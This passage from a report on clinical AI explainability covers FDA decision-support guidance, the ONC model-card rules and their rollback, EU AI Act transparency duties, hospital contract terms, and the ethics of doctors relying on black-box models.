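The 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds several useful changes but no fundamental shift. The largest change affects software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, developers seemed to need a list of options even where only one made clinical sense. The FDA hasn't changed its reading of the law, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program may now suggest one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions.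 Covington notes that the agency doesn't define when only one option is appropriate.

The old preference for lists may not have protected patients much anyway, given how often GPT-4's list misled radiologists in the experiment described earlier.

The FDA also now puts more weight on presenting the most important information first and avoiding overload. It has said that it may choose not to regulate a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, as long as the radiologist finalises the report and the program does not analyse the image.

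Urgent decisions still fall outside the exemption. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act at once has no time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse under pressure. In 2022 the agency placed this limit under the third condition, and critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. The agency now places it under the fourth. The version issued on 6 January 2026 still mentioned urgency under the third condition in at least one place, which might have been an oversight, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The FDA deleted the reference on 29 January.

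How far ahead a program predicts can affect whether the FDA enforces its device requirements. The agency does not plan to enforce them for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is also a device. The Michigan doctor's alert seems to fit that description, although the FDA names no products and its guidance isn't binding. The agency also doesn't define "time-critical", so developers of ward software have to guess how many hours ahead a prediction must look to fall outside the term.

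### Does the FDA require explainability?

The main text of the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support (CDS) doesn't use the word "explainability", and it mentions AI only once, as one of several methods that a developer might summarise for users. Some commentators still describe explainability as one of its main concerns. For example, Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) says that the guidance "emphasizes explainability and user understanding", which is fair only about user understanding.

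The mammogram example comes closest to the claim, because there the FDA objects that the doctor cannot see the key variables. The agency also writes that clinicians will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. These are recommendations to developers who want the exemption, and a developer may use another approach if it lets the clinician review the basis for the software's output.

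The guidance does not rule out black-box models either. The FDA wants background information in plain language, however complex the software is and even if its workings are secret. It does not ask developers to use an interpretable model, provide a particular kind of post-hoc explanation, or test whether an explanation is faithful. A developer could apparently answer the objection in the mammogram example with a sensible-looking list of variables that misstates what the model used.

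### The federal model card

Another part of the US health department, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), introduced a broader duty. ONC sets the standards for certified records software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects what they are paid. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

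In January 2024, ONC (2024) issued a rule known as HTI-1, which revised the certification criteria for decision support. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 facts about it available to users. ONC called these facts "source attributes", and together they amounted to a model card, a short document that states a model's purpose, training data, tested performance and limits. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) and HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describe what the card had to cover. The main items were:

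- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- what it outputs, which patients it is for and which uses are out of scope;
- whether it uses demographic data, social circumstances or health assessments as inputs;
- which data the developers trained and tested it on;
- how they validated it, how well it performs, and its known risks and limits;
- how they will maintain and monitor it.

Developers had to give users a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. They also had to manage the risks of each predictive tool.

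The card described the tool, not its individual outputs. The Michigan doctor could have learned from it what kind of patients the sepsis model was trained on, but not why this man's score had risen to 20. Still, clinicians mostly say they want to know about the tool.

In December 2025, ONC proposed ending the duty. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. According to the National Law Review, ONC had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14 after public comment. ONC kept the decision-support criterion but removed the source attributes, users' right to access and modify them, and the risk-management duty.

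### Did anyone read the cards?

ONC gave four reasons for proposing to end this duty. It said that most clinical users lack the time or technical background for this information, and that the expected benefits had not appeared. It also said that certified developers considered the duty unfair because technology companies outside the certification programme did not have it, and that ending it would promote innovation. The California Department of Justice (2026) quotes and disputes these reasons in a letter.

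ONC's most pointed claim was that no public evidence showed any doctor, nurse or administrator opening, recording or changing a source attribute. Producing the cards is wasted effort if hardly anyone reads them, but the duty had been in force for less than a year at the time, so researchers had had little time to study it. In the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, and developers had an interest in saying so. Bedside use is also a poor measure of a card's value, because a hospital committee that reads the card for a sepsis model and decides not to buy it protects patients even if their doctors never see the card.

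Bonta drew on an inquiry into hospital algorithms that his office began in 2022. Many hospitals told his office that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and that vendors withheld important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. He also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. This is good evidence that hospitals want the information, but it doesn't show that the federal card met the need. Members of such a coalition are also more likely than most to care about transparency.

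His argument from discrimination law is harder to answer. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar factors as inputs. The card had to disclose the use of specific demographic data, which gave hospitals some of the information they need to do this. That requirement on vendors is ending, but hospitals must still make the same efforts.

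Other commenters on HTI-5 similarly warned that the rule as a whole would leave providers to check capabilities themselves and bargain to keep them, and that vendors might sell the removed functions back as premium features. ONC replied that customers probably pay for these functions already and may now see them priced separately. The health department expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC assumes that developers will invest the savings rather than lower their prices.

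### The European rules

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make them transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and arrangements for human oversight. Developers must also describe features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't require them to build any.

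Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override the output and stop the system. The trial of AI literacy training described earlier suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much.

A clinical tool can become high-risk in two ways. It can be a device that medical device law requires an outside body to assess before sale, as most diagnostic software is, or its use can appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. An amending law called the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for both groups, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

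| Tool | Why it is high-risk | Articles 13 and 14 apply from | Can Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | Medical device law | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Emergency triage system | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Public authority's software for deciding who is eligible for healthcare | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Scribe that only drafts notes | Usually not high-risk | – | No |

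In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the EU AI Act under which Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to them directly.

People usually mean Article 86 when they speak of a right to an explanation. It lets a person ask the organisation that used the system to explain clearly the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

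The Article 86 right to an explanation covers only the uses listed in Annex III. The health-related ones are eligibility for public healthcare, risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, emergency call handling, and emergency triage. Reading mammograms and predicting sepsis on a ward aren't on the list, so a patient whose cancer the software missed can't use this right. EU data protection law gives separate rights over decisions made solely by automated means, but these generally don't cover a decision that a doctor genuinely makes herself.

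Even where Article 86 applies, it gives patients rather than clinicians the right to an explanation, and the hospital must provide it. If an emergency department's triage software puts a woman in a low-priority group, the hospital must be able to tell her what part the software played and what the decision was based on. The hospital needs information from the developer to do this, though not necessarily a description of the model's calculation.

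### What developers publish

Clinicians can't always look up basic facts about an authorised product. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) searched vendors' websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database for information on 14 AI radiology products certified in Europe. They asked 55 questions about each product, giving one point for a complete answer and half a point for a partial one. The median score was 29% of the available points, and scores ranged from 6% to 61%. The main gaps were in information about training data, ethical considerations and limits on where the product should be used.

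American records on AI medical devices are also incomplete. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale et al., 2024) examined 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 46% of the records gave detailed results of performance studies. About 82% did not report the age of the people studied, and 3.6% reported race or ethnicity. A doctor who wants to know whether a device works in patients over 80 usually can't find out from these records.

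Both studies measured what the public can see. Regulators may have received much more, and so may hospitals that asked for it.

### What a hospital can put in the contract

Developers can still supply model cards under HTI-5. ONC notes that removing a criterion doesn't require anyone to remove the function from a product, and a vendor that has already written the 31 entries can keep them up to date at modest cost. But a contract that requires only "certified" software will no longer guarantee that the hospital receives them. The hospital needs a clause that specifies the information, and Legal 500 advises providers to review their agreements for this reason.

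The old federal list is a good starting point, and the Coalition for Health AI has a model card of its own, which 36 health systems had taken up by the time of Bonta's letter. A hospital could add terms that neither card would secure by itself:

- a complete list of inputs, marking any that measure race, sex, age or disability;
- test results for each hospital and patient group, with the threshold and reference standard behind them, so that staff can put the questions in the validation section to the vendor;
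- the right to run the model silently on the hospital's own patients before switching it on, and to publish the results;
- notice before each update, with test results for the new version and time to test it locally;
- access to logs and earlier versions when the hospital investigates an injury;
- for software that drafts text, a link from each statement to the part of the recording or record that supports it;
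- a remedy, such as the right to cancel, if the vendor's information proves false.

The last term matters because the vendor writes the model card. Bonta cites a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products. Local testing lets the hospital check the vendor's figures for itself.

A large hospital group can probably obtain most of these terms. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may do better to buy jointly with others or insist on a shared template. Few vendors are likely to disclose the model's full calculation, and few hospitals could use it. But a description of the patients used to test the model is much simpler, and if a vendor won't provide it, the hospital can leave the tool switched off until it does.

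## May a clinician rely on a model that nobody can explain?

A hospital that negotiates well may obtain thorough test results for a model whose calculation even its developers cannot follow. Scholars disagree about whether a doctor may act on such a model's output. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers that argue for or against requiring explanations. They found no consensus, and no shift towards either side over the six years the papers span.

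Blackman and Veerapen object that many arguments for explanations assume an unexplained model makes the decision alone. They find the case against letting a model do that compelling. But that case doesn't settle how much weight a doctor should give the model's output when she examines the patient herself.

### Tested results without reasons

The philosopher Alex John London published the best-known defence of relying on black boxes in 2019. He points out that doctors already prescribe treatments they can't explain. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* disputes his conclusion but repeats two of his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although researchers still don't know why it works. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation, because medical theories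 are often less reliable than trial results.

The history of breast surgery supports him. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. This theory was easy to explain to patients, but it was wrong. Trials later showed that women lived just as long after smaller operations.

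London also argues that choosing a less accurate model because people can read it puts patients at risk. If 100 people in a screening programme have a disease, and a black box finds 90 of them where a readable model finds 85, choosing the readable model leaves five more people undiagnosed. The difference in accuracy arises mainly with images and free text, since readable models usually do about as well as black boxes on tables of patient data.

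Critics reply that an accurate model doesn't necessarily help patients. *To explain or not to explain?* describes a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. In an earlier study, it had recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner. A randomised trial confirmed its accuracy, but dispatchers who received its alerts were not significantly better at recognising arrests than those who didn't. They rarely acted adequately on the alerts, although they knew how well the system had performed. They may have distrusted it because it raised many false alarms, or because it gave neither reasons nor a level of confidence. The trial shows that researchers need to test a model together with its users. It does not show that an explanation would have helped.

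Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, set out why test results can justify believing an output. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that hospital staff may believe a program's recommended chemotherapy dose if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A short run of good results isn't enough, because it could be luck. If a sound program and a faulty one both got their first 20 doses right, only the sound one would be likely to get the next 20 right. The theory therefore asks for four kinds of evidence:

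- comparisons of the program's results with known solutions and real data;
- checks that the results don't depend on an arbitrary feature of the model;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can take the place of this evidence. A heat map comes from a second program, and a doctor needs grounds for trusting that program too. This is a good argument against untested post-hoc explanations, but a weaker one against interpretable models, where the doctor can read the calculation itself. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also point out that Durán and Jongsma elsewhere call transparency necessary for establishing reliability, and ask how this fits with their main claim.

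A more practical difficulty is that a model's reliability depends on the patients, the setting and the decision. At the Boston hospitals, the second Epic sepsis model was noticeably worse at ranking patients over 69 by risk than at ranking younger ones. A doctor with an 80-year-old patient needs evidence that the model is reliable for patients of that age, in her setting and for the decision she faces.

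### How far is a model like a drug?

A drug's active ingredient stays the same after the trial, but vendors update their models. Véliz and colleagues point out that many algorithms change as they receive new information, unlike the mechanism of aspirin. A hospital can solve part of this problem by refusing updates until it has tested them.

However, a hospital can't stop its patients from changing. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that grades the severity of cancers. It has learned that people who live near a toxic factory tend to have worse cancers, so it rightly gives them the more serious diagnosis when a scan is unclear. Five years later, the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still gives people who live nearby the more serious diagnosis. A drug's effects can differ between populations too, but human bodies vary less from one hospital to the next than cameras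 and record-keeping do. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who describes a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

A model's errors can also be harder to notice than a drug's. If a drug causes a rash, the patient notices, the doctor can report it, and the regulator can add it to the label. If the cancer model wrongly classifies a tumour as dangerous, a surgeon removes it and the patient stays well, which looks like a cure. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can expose such overtreatment. Some harms from drugs are equally hard to notice, such as a small rise in heart attacks among elderly patients, who already have many. But doctors know which organs a drug is likely to harm, and nobody has a comparable list of likely errors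 for most models.

Doctors also know more about lithium than London's example suggests. They can't explain why it steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys clear it and that too much is poisonous, so they measure its level in the blood and take particular care with patients whose kidneys are failing. This partial theory helps them recognise exceptions that no trial studied. With a black-box model, a doctor may have no idea which facts about a patient would make the output wrong.

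Blackman and Veerapen answer that clinicians can compare a patient with the people in the model's training data, just as they would with the participants in a drug trial. This works for age, sex and other characteristics that the developers reported, but not for a rare metabolic disease or a test that the laboratory ran on the wrong sample, because a summary of the training data won't include them.

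In their preprint *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski stress that drug development establishes not only whether a drug works but also its dose, its timing, who should not take it and the limits beyond which it stops being useful. They want developers to establish similar limits for a model, including who should use it, on what equipment and with what quality of data. Clinicians need this information as well as the model's area under the curve, just as they need to know a drug's dose as well as whether it works.

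The comparison therefore supports relying on a model that was tested in a trial, is used in the version tested, and comes with clear limits. The Swedish breast-screening system met these conditions in its trial. The comparison does not support relying on the many devices that reached the market without a clinical trial.

### The patient's questions

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann et al., 2020) examines explainability from the perspectives of several disciplines and applies four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. These principles can conflict. Respecting a patient's autonomy may require giving reasons for a recommendation, while doing good may require using the most accurate model, even if it can't supply those reasons. The later paper on the Copenhagen system concludes that each tool needs its own assessment,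 based on how well researchers have validated it, its role in the decision and who uses it.

Holm (2023) names the two main positions in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the Validation View, a doctor may use a black-box model's output if the model has passed tests like those required of drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor also needs an explanation of why the model produced that output. Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient make together, though he accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a validated model.

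His main example is a black box that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. She will want to know why this is better than a smaller operation, and her doctor can't answer by saying that the system is very accurate.

The ranking may also contain a judgement about what matters in life. Véliz and colleagues worry that neither doctor nor patient could tell how the model weighs a longer life against less pain. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* warns of a return to paternalism, with the machine instead of the doctor deciding what is best for the patient. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is offering only one option, not the hidden calculation. They would have the system list several suitable treatments, with the risks of each, for doctor and patient to discuss.

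This reply answers much of the objection. The developer can also state what the ranking is meant to maximise, such as five-year survival, without explaining how the network calculates it. The woman's doctor can then look for reasons for or against surgery in the pathology report and in trials of the two operations. If those sources give no reason to remove both breasts, the ranking alone is a poor basis for an irreversible operation.

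Holm accepts that current explanations of black boxes are imperfect, but argues that they could still be genuine. He compares them to the ideal gas law, a simplification that scientists use to explain how real gases behave. But physicists have measured where that law fails, for example at very high pressure, whereas few developers can say for which patients their explanations fail.

Defenders of black boxes also suspect a double standard. Abgrall and colleagues note that intensive care doctors often rely on intuition when they decide whom to admit, and nobody demands a full account of it. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* acknowledges that people are good at inventing reasons for their decisions afterwards, but argues that doctors still differ from risk scores in an important way, because a patient can question a doctor about the parts of the decision that matter to her.

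Patients often ask about things that explanation software doesn't calculate. According to Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Søren Holm, not the Sune Holm discussed above), a patient choosing a treatment may want to know how certain the diagnosis is. Her doctor then has to say how accurate the AI's advice is and give the reasons for following it. A patient who expected a different diagnosis wants to know why the expected one doesn't fit. A suspicious patient may ask who built the software and whether anyone has tested it for racial bias.

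SHAP and LIME both score the inputs for one patient, so Ploug and Holm are too sweeping when they write that explanation methods describe a model's general behaviour and not a particular output. But the scores seldom show a patient why her doctor ruled out the disease she had expected, and they don't show who built the software.

A patient who thinks the model's result is wrong needs a way to contest it. European law gives her a right to an explanation for only a few clinical uses, and Ploug and Holm argue that an explanation would often not be enough. Sometimes she needs a second opinion, preferably from a doctor who examines her before looking at the model's output, because a wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced specialists. She can also help find errors if she knows what data the model uses. She may notice, for example, that it relies on a test she never had.

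### A disagreement about a premature baby

Durán and Jongsma discuss a model that predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. Suppose such a model estimates that an eight-week-old girl has a 20% risk of infection within a day. The model is well calibrated at her hospital, but nobody can explain its output. Her doctor has just examined her and is confident she is well. Early antibiotics could save the girl's life if she is infected, but they could also cause side effects.

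Even doctors who accept the 20% could disagree about treatment. If a delay in treating an infected baby is *r* times as bad as treating a healthy one, antibiotics are worthwhile when

risk > 1 / (1 + r).

A doctor who sets *r* at 9 will treat above 10%, so she starts antibiotics, while a doctor who sets it at 3 will treat only above 25%, so he waits. Both could say they put safety first. Durán and Jongsma use this example to show that a reliable prediction can justify a belief without justifying an action.

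This girl's doctor, however, thinks 20% is far too high. On the Validation View, the doctor should still start from 20%, because her own confidence also comes from a process nobody can inspect, and probably nobody has measured how often she is right. On the Explanation View, she lacks the reasons she needs to justify treatment to the parents, so she should use the alert as a prompt to investigate. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* would generally allow her to use the model only if she could confirm its output independently. She can send blood for culture, but the result may take a day or more, so she has to decide whether to give antibiotics before it arrives.

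The doctor may know something that the model doesn't take into account. Suppose the girl had her routine vaccinations this morning. In very premature babies, these can cause pauses in breathing for a day or two, which could raise the score because the model uses breathing and heart rate. If vaccination isn't among the model's inputs, the doctor has a good reason to think that the risk is lower than 20%. She can check whether the score was low until the injections. She needs the earlier scores and a list of the inputs to do this, but she doesn't need to know how the model calculates the score.

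Without such a fact, the best evidence is what happened in earlier disagreements. During a silent trial, the hospital could ask doctors to record whether each baby seemed well, then follow the babies whom the model had put at about 20%. The results below are invented, for two hypothetical hospitals.

| Doctor's judgement | Babies | Infected at hospital A | Infected at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
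| Well | 150 | 6 (4%) | 27 (18%) |
| Unwell | 50 | 34 (68%) | 13 (26%) |
| All | 200 | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |

The model is equally well calibrated at both hospitals. At hospital A, the doctors' examinations add a lot of information beyond the score, and a baby who seems well has a 4% risk despite her score. Both doctors would wait and watch her closely. At hospital B, the examination adds little, and a baby who seems well still has an 18% risk. The doctor with the 10% threshold should give antibiotics even though she feels confident. She can truthfully explain to the parents that nearly one in five babies who looked well but had this score turned out to be infected.

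### Who answers for a mistake?

Abgrall and colleagues ask how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on models they don't fully understand. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors already do this with MRI scanners. Doctors understand enough to control the scanner, so they are responsible for how they use it. But an engineer can usually trace a fault in a scanner, while nobody may be able to trace a wrong output through a large network, which weakens the comparison. A doctor is responsible for deciding to rely on a model, but it isn't fair to hold her responsible for a defect that no one could have shown her.

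*Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* describes legal responsibility for harm from AI-supported diagnosis as not fully settled. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether the doctor took reasonable care, which depends partly on what she knew or should have known. Blackman and Veerapen compare a black-box model to a clinical guideline, and argue that a doctor can do her job diligently without an explanation. Doctors follow guidelines without rereading every study behind them, but they are still at fault if they apply one to a patient it plainly doesn't fit.

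By the same reasoning, even without an explanation, a doctor could fairly be blamed for using a model on children when the developer had tested it only on adults, or for sending home a feverish, confused man because his sepsis score was low. It would be unfair to blame her if the model had drifted over several months, because she couldn't have detected this from one patient and the hospital should have been monitoring the model's performance.

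A false explanation can shift the blame further from the doctor. Suppose her screen gives "high lactate" as the reason for an alert, but the model had responded to the time at which someone ordered the test. If the lactate was high, she had no way to notice that the explanation was false. The developer is more at fault for displaying an explanation without testing whether it reflected what the model used, and the hospital may share the blame if it never asked about such tests. If the lactate was normal, the explanation contradicted the patient's results, and she should have looked into it before acting.

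Doctors also risk blame when they override a model that turns out to be right. The Copenhagen protocol handles this sensibly by requiring the dispatcher to ask again, after an alert, whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and then allowing her to disregard the alert if she suspects a false alarm. A dispatcher who skips the questions has failed in an easy duty, but one who asks them and is misled by the caller's answers has done what the protocol required. A hospital that says only that "the clinician remains responsible" gives its doctors no such guidance and puts all the blame on people who know less about the model than the hospital and the vendor do.
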